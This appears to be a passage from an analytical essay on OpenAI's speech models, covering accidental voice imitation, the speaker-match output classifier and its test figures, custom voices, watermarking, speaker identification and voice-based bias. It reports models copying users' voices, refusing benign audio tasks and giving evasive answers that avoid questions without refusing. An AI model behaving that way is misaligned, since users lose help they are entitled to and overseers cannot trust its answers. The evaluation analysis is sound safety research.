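A missing or weakened boundary would explain when the model slips into the user's voice, and training on recorded conversations might explain why it predicts that voice at all. Défossez and colleagues first trained Moshi on 7 million hours of audio with all speakers mixed into one stream, and later on 2,000 hours of telephone calls between pairs of people. OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data included audio but doesn't say what the recordings contained. If they included interviews, podcasts or calls, the model would have learned that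 a voice from earlier in a conversation usually comes back.

On this view, imitation can happen without any marker failing. The model would have learned the habits of conversation too well, and post-training would not have fully suppressed them. Imitation should then occur where people normally reply, such as after the assistant asks a question, and as often in a quiet room as in a noisy car. The correlation OpenAI reported with short, inaudible messages is somewhat at odds with this being the full explanation. But that correlation covers only some of the cases, and the two explanations are compatible.

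Echo is another possible cause, although OpenAI doesn't mention it. In hands-free use, a phone plays the assistant's answer through a loudspeaker, and the microphone may pick it up. The user's turn then contains the preset voice too, which would blur the link between each voice and its role. Défossez and colleagues simulated this echo by adding a faint copy of Moshi's speech to the user's stream after a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds. If echo is a cause, driving could lead to imitation even when the user's messages are audible. However, phones try to cancel their own echo, and echo wouldn't explain the cases that OpenAI associates with coughing.

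The position of the voice sample might also matter. The sample comes at the beginning of the input, so it gets further from the reply as the conversation grows, while the user's latest turn comes immediately before the reply. The assistant's own earlier answers repeat the preset voice and should make up for much of this, and Moshi's steady results over 45 seconds don't support the idea. If position matters, imitation should become more common late in long conversations, but OpenAI hasn't published when in a conversation its cases occurred.

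Anyone with an open single-stream model could test these explanations against each other. They would replay the same conversations with the end-of-turn marker intact, misplaced or deleted, add noise or echo to some of the copies, and compare the first seconds of each reply with the user's voice and the model's usual voice. If faulty turn boundaries are the main cause, imitation should increase sharply when the marker is deleted, even in clean audio. If echo is the main cause, imitation should appear in the copies with echo even when every marker is in place.

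## How OpenAI kept the model to approved voices

OpenAI used two safeguards to keep GPT-4o from speaking in a copied voice. It trained the model to answer in the preset voice, and it ran a separate classifier that checked the voice while the answer was still coming out. Training makes slips less frequent. The classifier has no effect on their frequency, but it can cut off an answer before the user hears much of it. In rough terms:

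slips that get past the classifier = conversations × chance of a slip × share of slips missed

OpenAI's published figures cover only the last factor. The company didn't report how often the model departed from the approved voices before or after training, so nobody outside it can tell how much the training helped.

### Training on the actor's voice

In all of its audio post-training, OpenAI reports, the ideal replies used the voice sample in the system message as the "base voice". In the usual form of such training, the developer gives the model a conversation up to the point where the assistant should speak, together with an ideal reply, and adjusts the network to reduce a penalty:

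penalty = −[log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the audio tokens of the ideal reply, and c is the conversation so far, including the voice sample. The penalty is small when the model gives those tokens a high probability. The tokens encode the actor's voice as well as the words, so the model has to predict the right voice to keep the penalty small, even though the last voice in c is the user's.

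OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of input voices so that it would work equally well for everyone. A likely side effect is that the model learned not to base the voice of its reply on the user's voice, since training paired many different users' voices with replies in a preset voice. The developers of Moshi, another speech model, credited similar training for its consistent voice.

This kind of training has diminishing returns. Suppose, to simplify, that the first slice of a reply can only be in the right voice or the wrong one. If the model gives the right voice a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that slice is 0.69. At 0.99 it is 0.01, and at 0.9999 it is 0.0001. A penalty that small leaves training almost nothing to correct, but a risk of one in 10,000 at the start of every reply would still produce about 100 slips per million replies. The risk after a cough or a cut-off sentence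 could be much higher if the training data contained few such turns. OpenAI doesn't say whether it added more such turns after it noticed the connection with short, inaudible messages.

Ideal replies are also a poor way to teach the model to recover from a change of voice. The assistant uses the preset voice throughout each one, so the replies contain no examples of returning to it. OpenAI could have penalised changes of voice in answers the model generated itself, but it describes no such training.

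### Measuring whether two voices match

The second safeguard, which OpenAI calls a "standalone output classifier", runs during audio generation. It blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the preset voice chosen for the conversation, even if the speaker matches another approved voice. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the classifier's design, but the name it uses in a footnote, "speaker match classifier", suggests speaker verification, the standard technique for checking whether a recording comes from a particular person.

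Speaker verification generally starts with a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on recordings of many people so that two recordings of the same person get similar lists, whatever the person is saying. They store the embedding of a reference recording, here the preset voice, and compare new speech with it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

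similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The similarity scores for VALL-E were calculated this way.

The developer then sets a threshold, and the software raises an alarm when the score falls below it. Choosing the threshold is hard because the same person's voice varies. In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, and the preset voice's embedding is (3, 4).

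| Speech in the output | Embedding | Similarity to the preset voice |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voice, speaking calmly | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Preset voice, shouting | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| Copy of a user who sounds like the actor | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| Copy of a user who sounds quite different | (4, −3) | 0.00 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches only the last voice. Raising it to 0.9 catches both copied voices but also cuts off the preset voice whenever it shouts. No threshold classifies all four correctly. This is a problem for Advanced Voice Mode because OpenAI wanted it to be expressive, and every whisper or laugh makes the preset voice less like its reference.

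A check of this kind also needs enough speech. An embedding computed from a quarter of a second depends heavily on which vowel it contains, so systems commonly use a second or more. If the software examines the last two seconds, then one second after the voice changes, half of that window still contains the preset voice, and the score may not have fallen far enough to raise an alarm. Shortening the window allows faster detection but causes more errors.

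Users need not experience all of this delay. If the model generates speech faster than the phone plays it, the software can check a sentence before anybody hears it. In the forum story about "Here is Frederik", though, the user recognised the copied voice as his own before the app blocked the response. If his account is accurate, the check worked, but only after a few words had played.

OpenAI had an easier task than a bank that verifies callers by voice, because it had only a few voices to check for and could generate as many reference recordings of each as it liked. The classifier also doesn't depend on knowing why the model changes voice, so it should catch requested and unintended copies equally well.

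### A perfect score on three kinds of clip

OpenAI reports that in internal tests its system catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice. It also reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real deviations that raise an alarm.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

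The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt, and various recordings of people. Only the clips with a voice from the prompt are examples of the fault itself. The other two kinds may well be easier to detect, because OpenAI chose its preset voices to be distinct from each other, and a recording of a person can differ from the model's output in ways unrelated to the speaker, such as microphone quality.

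The word "meaningful" also makes the 100% harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which deviations were meaningful. If its staff left out brief or slight changes of voice, missing them wouldn't have lowered the classifier's score. There may have been good reasons to leave them out, since few users would care about such small changes. But then the result wouldn't show whether the classifier catches gradual drift, which later became a common complaint.

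The figures for other languages come from a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and OpenAI warns that performance differs among them. The classifier had already worked unevenly on the red teamers' multilingual recordings. OpenAI says the system ends more non-English conversations than necessary and describes this as a problem of product quality and usability.

The table makes that problem look tiny. With perfect recall, a precision of 0.96 means 4.2 false alarms for every 100 correct ones, and 0.95 means 5.3. A gap that small would hardly be worth admitting, so the average probably hides some languages in which the classifier did much worse. Speaker verification is often less accurate when the reference recording and the new speech are in different languages. If OpenAI's references were mostly in English, ChatGPT would have cut off conversations in Hindi or Korean more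 often, even when the model was using an approved voice.

### Illustration: how many slips could the test have missed?

OpenAI concludes from the 100% result that the remaining risk of unauthorized voice generation is "minimal". How well the result supports this conclusion depends partly on how many deviations the test included, which OpenAI doesn't report.

Suppose the test contained n independent deviations and the classifier caught them all. If its true recall is r, the chance of that result is rⁿ. Solving rⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest recall compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. This lower bound is about 1 − 3/n unless n is very small.

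| Deviations tested, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 90% |
| 100 | about 97% |
| 300 | about 99% |
| 3,000 | about 99.9% |

A perfect score on 300 clips therefore supports a claim of about 99%. The evidence is weaker for the fault that matters, the model copying a voice from its prompt, if most of the clips were other preset voices and recordings of people. If only 30 clips contained that fault, the lower bound on the detection rate for it would be about 90%. OpenAI called the fault rare, so it may have had few real examples, although it could have produced more by deliberately provoking the model.

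The formula also works only if the test clips resemble the unintended voice changes that happen in use. OpenAI mentions no separate results for noisy calls, very short interjections or users who sound like the preset voice, the cases where one would expect a speaker check to fail.

The claim of minimal risk still holds up fairly well under this calculation. If one conversation in 10,000 has a slip and the classifier misses 1% of them, a copied voice gets through in one conversation in a million. If it misses 10%, a copied voice gets through in one in 100,000. A service with 100 million voice conversations a week would have between 100 and 1,000 uncaught slips, enough for occasional forum posts but a very small risk for any one user. These results are proportional to the slip rate, which is invented.

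### Illustration: how many alarms would be false?

Precision is harder to generalize from a test to real use, because it depends on how common deviations are. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 test conversations contained a deviation. With perfect recall, the classifier would stop all 1,000, and at a precision of 0.96 it would also wrongly stop about 42 of the 1,000 normal conversations, or 4.2%.

Now apply that rate to a million real conversations, of which 100 have a deviation. The classifier catches all 100, but it also stops 4.2% of the other 999,900, which is about 41,700 conversations. Only 0.24% of its alarms are correct. The same precision of 0.96 leads to very different results if the test contained a smaller share of deviations:

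| Share of test conversations with a deviation | Normal conversations stopped, per million in real use | Share of real alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 41,700 | 0.24% |
| 1 in 100 | about 420 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 96% |

All three rows assume that one real conversation in 10,000 has a deviation. The first row is probably too pessimistic, since a product that needlessly disconnected one caller in 24 would have attracted far more complaints. The last row is probably too optimistic, because it requires a test with the same share of deviations as real use, but OpenAI seems to have collected deviations deliberately. OpenAI's admission about needless disconnections also suggests that false alarms were frequent enough to notice.

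If most alarms are false, OpenAI can't measure how often the model copies a user's voice by counting the calls the classifier ends. Someone would have to listen to a sample of those calls, or use software to compare the model's voice with the user's. OpenAI has published no count based on such checks.

A dropped call is much less harmful than hearing a copy of one's own voice, so a developer can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the dropped calls fall more on speakers of languages other than English, whereas anyone might hear a copied voice.

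### Odd sounds after release

Some users of Advanced Voice Mode reported voice changes after its release. In the forum thread *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, a user who had read about the incidents in testing "some months ago" reported that the same thing had just happened to him. He posted a recording and said the imitation occurred a minute and a half in. He said ChatGPT had been telling him that it wrote text and then converted it to speech, and he pointed out that such a system would be unlikely to make this mistake. Another user replied that the app had said something in their own voice that they had never said.

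Nobody appears to have verified either report, and neither user mentions the app ending the call. If the reports are accurate, the classifier missed the unapproved voice or caught it late. That could happen with a recall of 99% or a much lower one.

There are more reports from developers, but they mostly describe the voice changing in other ways. EricStarker's *AMA* (2024), a question-and-answer page on Microsoft's community site, covers the version of GPT-4o's audio model that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service. In October 2024 a customer wrote there that the model sometimes changed its voice or made tuneful sounds. Travis Wilson of Microsoft recognised the problem and said that a few weeks earlier the model had tended to start giggling in the middle of a response. He expected new versions to do better. In the meantime he recommended written instructions and sample exchanges,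 and said that even gentle reminders to keep the same voice helped.

In the thread *Realtime API* on OpenAI's forum, a developer described replies in Hindi that changed pitch after about ten words, sometimes going from a female voice to a male one. This suggests that the disconnections in languages other than English may also have happened because the model really drifted further from the preset voice in those languages. If so, some of the alarms that users found needless were correct. Developers in a later thread, *Realtime API 1.5*, also complained that the tone or accent changed during a conversation.

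A voice change in a developer's application shows how much trouble the underlying model could have keeping one voice. It doesn't prove that the classifier missed anything, because OpenAI's 2024 description of the classifier is about ChatGPT.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. In a clip, a Reddit user asks about download speeds, and the preset voice "Sol" becomes steadily more demonic as it answers. TechRadar couldn't reproduce the effect. The demonic voice was neither an approved voice nor, presumably, the user's, so a classifier that compared it with a fixed recording of Sol should eventually have flagged it. Perhaps it did, but only after the distorted speech had played.

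The firmest evidence comes from OpenAI's own *ChatGPT release notes*. The entry for 7 June 2025 announces a more natural Advanced Voice Mode for paying users and lists two known problems. The update could cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch, more noticeably with some voices than with others, and "rare hallucinations" persisted, in which the app produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. OpenAI said it was working on a solution. Free users got the same update on 17 July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural* mentions one user who reported hearing an advertisement during a conversation, when OpenAI didn't run any.

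In 2024, OpenAI built filters to detect and block outputs containing music, mainly for copyright reasons, but something musical was still getting through a year later. The advertisements are harder to explain. The voice classifier should have stopped them if the model spoke them in another voice, but not if it used its preset voice. OpenAI doesn't say which happened.

These sounds and the copied voices may have a common origin. If GPT-4o's training recordings included broadcasts, the model would have learned that advertisements and bursts of music often interrupt conversation. A check on the speaker's identity can't catch everything a speech model might add. The thread *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling* describes a reply whose audio contained more than twice as much speech as its transcript, with content unrelated to the conversation. A filter applied only to the transcript would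 miss the extra speech, and a voice classifier would pass it if it were in an approved voice.

OpenAI also continued to work on the models themselves. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes new versions of OpenAI's smaller audio models as having more stable voices and fewer hallucinations during silence or background noise. These conditions are close to those OpenAI had linked to voice imitation, so this work may have reduced imitation too. The only figures for hallucinations are for a speech transcription model, which produced about 70% fewer than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o transcription models in a test with recorded background noise.

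### Voices that customers supply

In 2024 the approved voices were a few that OpenAI had made with actors. OpenAI now lets some customers add their own. According to its guide to custom voices, an eligible organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings for use with GPT-Live and other audio models. Each voice requires two recordings of the same person. In one, the person reads a set sentence giving consent, and the request fails if they depart from the script. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy, which must contain at least five seconds of speech for GPT-Live.

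The service rejects the request if the speakers in the two recordings don't match. This check also uses speaker verification, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method here either. A match can't by itself show that a living person read the consent sentence, because somebody could generate both recordings with another company's cloning tool. OpenAI also limits the feature to eligible customers, which probably protects against that better than the comparison does.

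Any developer who uses OpenAI's API can also create a voice without a recording or consent by writing a description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. OpenAI forbids developers from requesting the voice of a named person, a public figure, a fictional character or a child, and it warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. For better results, it advises developers to repeat the description in the instructions for each conversation.

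Customers now pay for the same voice-copying ability that may cause accidental imitation. According to OpenAI's guide, the model "copies exactly what you give it", including pauses and habits. OpenAI therefore has to control when the model uses this ability.

Custom voices also make the approved list much longer. Speaker verification can handle this, because adding a voice only requires storing another embedding. But OpenAI may have less than a minute of reference audio to compare a custom voice's output with, and it doesn't say whether it runs the 2024 check on custom voices.

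### GPT-Live and the missing figure

For GPT-Live, OpenAI had red teamers test the model without the surrounding safety software, starting with a version that had no safety training. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default" in the early findings, and it concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm. This finding is encouraging in a way the 2024 figures for classifier recall aren't, because it concerns the model itself rather than the software around it.

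The finding is vague, however, because OpenAI doesn't describe the attempts or give their number. The words "cloning" and "impersonation" suggest that testers asked the model to copy somebody, but a model can decline every such request and still switch to the user's voice unintentionally, for example after a cough. The July 2026 card has numerical results for several kinds of harmful content but none for changes of voice, and no equivalent of the 2024 precision and recall figures. In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentions safeguards to prevent GPT-Live from imitating a real person's voice but doesn't say what they are.

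Checking the speaker may also be harder with GPT-Live, because the model murmurs "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking, and these sounds are too short for a reliable embedding. One of the earlier forum stories involved a "yeah" like this. But GPT-Live's full-duplex design should make a cough less likely to set off a full reply. GPT-Live-1.1 added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish on 15 October 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes. If OpenAI still compares speech with a reference recording, a reference in the right language should reduce needless disconnections.

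OpenAI has also made some of its audio traceable after a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), supported audio from ChatGPT and the API has carried a SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026. Google DeepMind developed this signal, which software can detect. The watermark can help if a recording circulates and people disagree about who was speaking, but it doesn't stop the model from copying a voice or help a user who hears the copy live.

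Watermarking could also settle some doubts about reports like those on the forum. A user who records a conversation and believes one sentence copies her voice could submit that sentence to OpenAI's public verification tool. If the tool found a watermark, that would be good evidence that the model produced the sentence. For audio, the tool checks only for the watermark, whereas for images it can also read signed information about the file's origin, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*. A negative result would prove little, because editing or converting a recording may remove the watermark.

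## Identifying speakers and judging them by their voices

OpenAI's voice classifier controls which voice GPT-4o speaks in, but not what the model can infer from the user's voice. If some training recordings connected voices with names, perhaps because a radio host introduced a guest, the model could have learned to recognise those people. A user could then play it a recording and ask who was speaking.

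OpenAI calls identifying speakers by voice a privacy risk, especially for private individuals and for obscure recordings of public figures, and says it could aid surveillance. The risk is greater for obscure recordings because listeners may not already know who is speaking in a leaked phone call, as they would in a televised speech.

GPT-4o can only name people whose voices and names it has learned, which presumably excludes most of the public. But someone with one labelled recording of a private person could ask the model whether a second recording contains the same voice. This is speaker verification, which OpenAI probably uses to check the model's output. It would be enough to find one person in hours of intercepted calls.

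### Lincoln's words in anybody's voice

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a person by voice but still answer questions about famous quotations. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when a random person says "four score and seven years ago", the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but refuse to identify a celebrity who says a random sentence.

Naming Lincoln as the speaker is literally wrong, since he died before anybody could have recorded him. The rule makes more sense if it is about evidence, with GPT-4o allowed to use the words but not the sound of the voice. The exception in OpenAI's preprint for recordings whose content explicitly identifies the speaker follows the same principle. In both cases a model with only a transcript could give the answer, so the rule limits GPT-4o to roughly what ChatGPT's older chain of models could have worked out.

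| Correct behaviour | Early model | Released model | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a voice | 0.83 | 0.98 | 17% | 2% |
| Name the source of a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 30% | 17% |

OpenAI reports gains of 14 and 12 points, although the scores in its table differ by 15 and 13. Rounding can explain this. For example, scores of 0.834 and 0.976 round to 0.83 and 0.98 but are only 14.2 points apart.

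Both scores rose, which is a good sign. If the model had only learned to refuse more often, it would have got worse at quotations, so the training seems to have taught GPT-4o something about the difference between identifying a speaker by words and by voice. It still failed on about one quotation in six, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may wrongly refuse to name the source. Such a refusal does less harm than identifying someone by voice, because the user can look up the quotation, whereas revealing a person's name can't be undone.

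The 2% is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how many recordings it tested or how often the model gave the correct name when it failed to refuse.

### Refusals that depend on the question

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) at National Taiwan University found that GPT-4o's refusals were inconsistent. For *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, they tested the October 2024 developer version of GPT-4o's audio model on Dynamic-SUPERB, a collection of 180 tasks involving speech, music and other sounds. They counted refusals once by searching the answers for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and again by having a small text model judge whether each answer was a refusal. They did not try to get around the safeguards.

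In two of the tasks, the model has to judge whether the same person is speaking in different recordings. GPT-4o tended to refuse the one named "Speaker Verification" and to answer the one named "SUPERB SV". Lin and colleagues consider the tasks fundamentally the same and suspect that the wording of the instructions caused the different responses, though they also mention audio quality as a possible cause. OpenAI's published rule is about naming people and doesn't mention matching two voices, so it's unclear which response OpenAI wanted.

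GPT-4o also refused almost every question about a speaker's age or gender. On a separate set of 10,000 audio-understanding questions, it refused only 0.76% or 1.38%, depending on the method of counting. But it also refused some tasks with no obvious connection to privacy, such as counting the speakers in a recording or marking the beats in a piece of music. Lin and colleagues think it may refuse some tasks that are too hard for it to avoid giving false information. If so, a refusal to match two voices could result from a privacy rule, a lack of ability, or both.

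A later test points more towards a privacy rule. In *SEA-SpeechBench*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked various models the same-speaker question, using 7,827 samples in six languages spoken in Southeast Asia. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the time and was right whenever it answered. Liao and colleagues interpret this as deliberate abstention. The perfect record could also mean that GPT-4o answered only the easiest cases, such as a man's voice followed by a woman's. The best of the other models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 58 out of 100 on a measure where guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common.

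GPT-4o also kept much of its ability to identify speakers by voice after it was trained to refuse. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on recordings of 12 public figures, including politicians, entertainers, researchers and a poet. The recordings came from videos released after GPT-4o's training data ended and excluded every clip whose speaker the model could name from a transcript. Under the instructions chosen for the test, GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the requests, depending on the person. When it answered, its accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 100% across the 12 people, and it was right more than half the time for five of them.

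Picking famous names at random could not produce such results, but the model may have used clues other than the voice. A transcript too vague to identify a speaker can still narrow the choice, and so can the sound of a familiar studio. The 100% is also weaker evidence if the model tended to guess that person's name whenever it was unsure. Even with these reservations, OpenAI's score of 0.98 probably reflects how GPT-4o responds to straightforward requests rather than what a determined user could get from it. OpenAI has published no comparable score for GPT-Live.

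Refusing every question about who is speaking would also have a downside. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that must keep one user's information from another, points out that a speech model has to infer from the sound of a voice whom it is talking to. If a family's kitchen assistant can't tell a parent from a visitor, it can't keep the parent's private information from the visitor.

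### Intelligence, accent and income

OpenAI has separate rules for claims about a speaker's traits. GPT-4o should refuse to make ungrounded inferences, which are claims that audio alone can't support. The card's examples include intelligence, religion, race, occupation, politics, personality, attractiveness, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. For sensitive trait attribution, where audio could plausibly support the claim, the model should answer cautiously. If asked about an accent, it should say something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

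Ungrounded inferences about a speaker can cause people to lose opportunities, and can portray a group in a demeaning way. When a model identifies a speaker's accent or nationality, OpenAI worries about surveillance and about worse service for people with certain voices.

OpenAI's combined accuracy score for the two rules rose from 0.60 in the early model to 0.84 in the released one. The score doesn't show which mistakes remain. Guessing somebody's intelligence and needlessly refusing to describe an accent both count as errors, though the first is much worse.

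In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about eight speaker traits, one at a time, with no context apart from the recording. They used 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the facts about each speaker from biographies and other records. The table compares GPT-4o's audio model with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives correct answers as percentages of all questions, including those the model refused.

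| Trait | GPT-4o refused | GPT-4o correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro refused | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 0% | 0.8% | 39.1% |
| Income | 94.2% | under 0.1% | 46.3% | 34.6% |
| Education | 65.0% | 20.7% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Gender | 63.4% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 93.9% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 54.1% |
| Social stratum | 49.3% | 15.3% | 5.1% | 47.2% |
| Age | 25.9% | 2.6% | 0% | 38.6% |
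| Health | 20.2% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o was by far the more cautious of the two, but it didn't follow OpenAI's rules very closely. Under those rules, it should answer questions about accent and refuse questions about social class, yet it refused slightly more often on accent.

GPT-4o's refusal rates probably also understate how evasive it was. On questions about gender, it responded without refusing 36.6% of the time but was right on only 4.3% of all questions, or about one in eight of those it didn't refuse. Random guessing would have done better if the choices were male and female, so many of these responses must have avoided the question without wording that counted as a refusal.

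The near-total refusals on age that Lin and colleagues saw don't reappear here. They also seem to be absent from *SEA-SpeechBench*, where GPT-4o scored 36.9 on age recognition, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It could hardly have reached that score by declining to answer. The studies used different questions and possibly different versions of the model. *WavBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o recognises languages and emotions well but does much worse on age and accent, and suggests that such models may put less weight on demographic classification. Training the model to refuse or hedge could produce the same pattern even if it could detect age and accent just as well.

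The *HearSay* results also cast doubt on the term "ungrounded", because OpenAI's definition assumes that a recording can't reveal a speaker's socio-economic status. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, from Alibaba, got income right 61.2% of the time and education 58.3%. When Wang and colleagues gave models only transcripts of the lectures, they did worse than random guessing, so the useful information must have been in the sound. Some of it may have come from the lecture hall or the microphone, since wealthy institutions can afford better ones. But accents often vary with class and ethnicity, so a model that detects an accent also gets some information about both.

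Guesses about people based on their voices can be more accurate than chance and still be a poor basis for a claim about a particular person. OpenAI's rule against them is easier to defend by arguing that they cause harm than by arguing that they are impossible.

A series of permitted answers about traits such as accent and nationality could also help someone find a speaker whom GPT-4o would refuse to name. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) describes each speaker in a dataset by a set of traits that software inferred from the voice. For 31.9% of the speakers, nobody else in the dataset had the same combination. The true traits would have singled out 38.9%, so the software's mistakes protected people only a little. These percentages would be lower in a large city than in a dataset, but the traits could still help to narrow a search.

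Instructions can make some models more careful. When Wang and colleagues told six models not to infer personal attributes, the average refusal rate rose from 27.8% to 99.9% for questions about income, but only from 0.86% to 0.87% for questions about gender.

### When the voice affects another answer

Refusal training works on questions about the speaker, but it doesn't stop the speaker's voice from influencing answers to other questions, which the model may have no reason to refuse.

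He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices say the same sentence, in which an employee claims to be a great construction worker, and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (34.8%). When the job was makeup salesperson, it recommended promotion for 45% of the male voices and 26% of the female ones. They ran the model without random sampling, so differences between its answers had to come from the recordings. With so few voices, though, the gap for the salesperson could easily be due to which ones they happened to use. Some variations of the experiment also showed less bias or none.

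As He and colleagues point out, a system that transcribes speech before passing it to a text model would have avoided this problem. If the transcription had been accurate, the text model would have received the same sentence 43 times.

Other studies find that the effect varies widely between models and tasks. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) measures social bias in answers to spoken questions. The speaker's gender and accent significantly shifted the scores of one open model, LLaMA-Omni, but had almost no effect on another, Qwen2-Audio, so a model can process speech directly without much bias of this kind. *VIBE* (2026) tested accents with recordings of 24 people reading English sentences. On its measure of bias, the models averaged 8.25 in a task that involved giving advice but only 1.97 in one named Candidate Review. Perhaps developers have worked harder on fairness in selection decisions than in casual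 advice, where few people would look for discrimination.

Models can also show bias when a user disputes their answer. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) found that two models reversed an initial "no" most often for older men and least often for young women.

Some researchers want a model to respond to these traits. *ParaS2S* (2025) gives its top mark to replies that reflect the user's age or gender, so a model that followed OpenAI's cautious approach might score lower. In one example, the model should give the right guidance when a child tries to buy alcohol. Judging age by voice could help there, because the child has a reason to lie about it. Another example, suggesting different swimwear to men and women, is less persuasive because the assistant could ask the user's gender.

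OpenAI promoted GPT-4o partly on its ability to hear how people feel, but the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems from inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except in narrow circumstances such as medical use. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's instructions included this prohibition, while other parts of the instructions pressed it to answer. When asked about 174 clips in a simulated legal workplace, GPT-4o refused only 43.1% of the time with audio, but every time with just the transcript.

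### Accents and the quality of service

A model can perform worse for some voices than for others even if it never comments on them. OpenAI tested for this by keeping the assistant's voice fixed and varying the user's. It had Voice Engine read the test questions using three of its own preset voices and 27 human voice samples, from men and women in a wide range of countries.

The capability tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA and part of MMLU) and common sense or text completion (HellaSwag and LAMBADA). GPT-4o did marginally but not significantly worse on all four with the human voices than with the preset voices. If it had done equally well with both groups and the tests were independent, all four would have favoured the preset voices one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of a small gap. In a separate test of safety behaviour, OpenAI found no overall difference between voices.

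An average over 27 voices could hide a serious problem for a few people. If GPT-4o scored 18 points lower with three of the voices and its scores with the other 24 stayed the same, the average would fall by only two points.

The test speech was also easier than real speech. It was all in English, and Voice Engine generated it from fluent written sentences, without the hesitations or unusual grammar of somebody speaking a second language. Voice Engine may also have softened some accents. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic input can miss differences in intonation, background noise and people talking over each other, and says future tests should include other languages.

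Software that transcribes speech has long made more errors with some accents than with others. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) cites an audit in which five commercial systems all made more errors with African American speakers. Newer systems have not reliably solved the problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares the share of words that successive generations of speech recognition models get wrong. Some of the latest models had error rates 10 percentage points higher for minority accents than for standard American or British English, and the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation to the next, by as much as 65%.

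ChatGPT's older voice mode relied on transcription, so it could fail in the same way. A speech-to-speech model might handle accents better because it doesn't depend on a single transcript that may be wrong, but OpenAI's test doesn't compare the two designs.

### Photographs, writing and voices

OpenAI dealt with a problem similar to speaker identification in 2023. Users could give GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a photograph of a stranger and ask for the person's name. OpenAI's main remedy, as with voices, was to train the model to refuse. Faces and voices are both biometrics, physical characteristics that can identify somebody. A caption under a photograph gives the model a legitimate source for the name, as Lincoln's words do in a recording.

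Inferring traits from voices has an older counterpart in text. According to Wang and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer an author's personal attributes from writing alone, and later researchers also profiled people from images. A text model can do this because it has learned which details tend to go together. For example, someone who complains about a particular tram line has probably revealed their city. An audio model can similarly connect the pronunciation of a vowel with a region.

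Writers, however, have more control over what they reveal. They can delete the mention of the tram line or ask somebody else to rephrase the message. Speakers can leave out the tram line too, but they can't easily hide their pitch, accent or other recognisable qualities of their voice. Voice-changing software exists, but few people would use it for everyday requests such as asking for a recipe. People who don't want to be recognised can type instead, but that is little help to those who can't type easily or to bystanders whose voices the microphone picks up.

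People also choose when to show a model a photograph, but every spoken request includes their voice, which can identify them. They may have no interest in being recognised and may not realise it is possible.

Existing safeguards for text are of limited use against identifying speakers by voice. A filter applied to the transcript of a reply can detect a name, but not whether the model got it from the conversation or from the voice. The model does seem able to protect a spoken secret, since *AudioTrust* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's audio model never disclosed a social security number from a recorded conversation.

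The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, fingerprints and face geometry, but not writing samples. Companies must get informed written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and individuals can sue if they don't. He et al. warn that a model able to recognise people by voice may store the kind of information the act covers, although their experiments don't establish that GPT-4o does so in a legal sense.

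They recommend least privilege, a principle from computer security under which each part of a system gets only the information it needs. For many applications, this would mean going back to giving the model a transcript instead of audio. A company that screens job applicants would lose little by doing so. But a language tutor that corrects pronunciation needs the sound, so its developer would have to rely on training the model not to misuse the audio.

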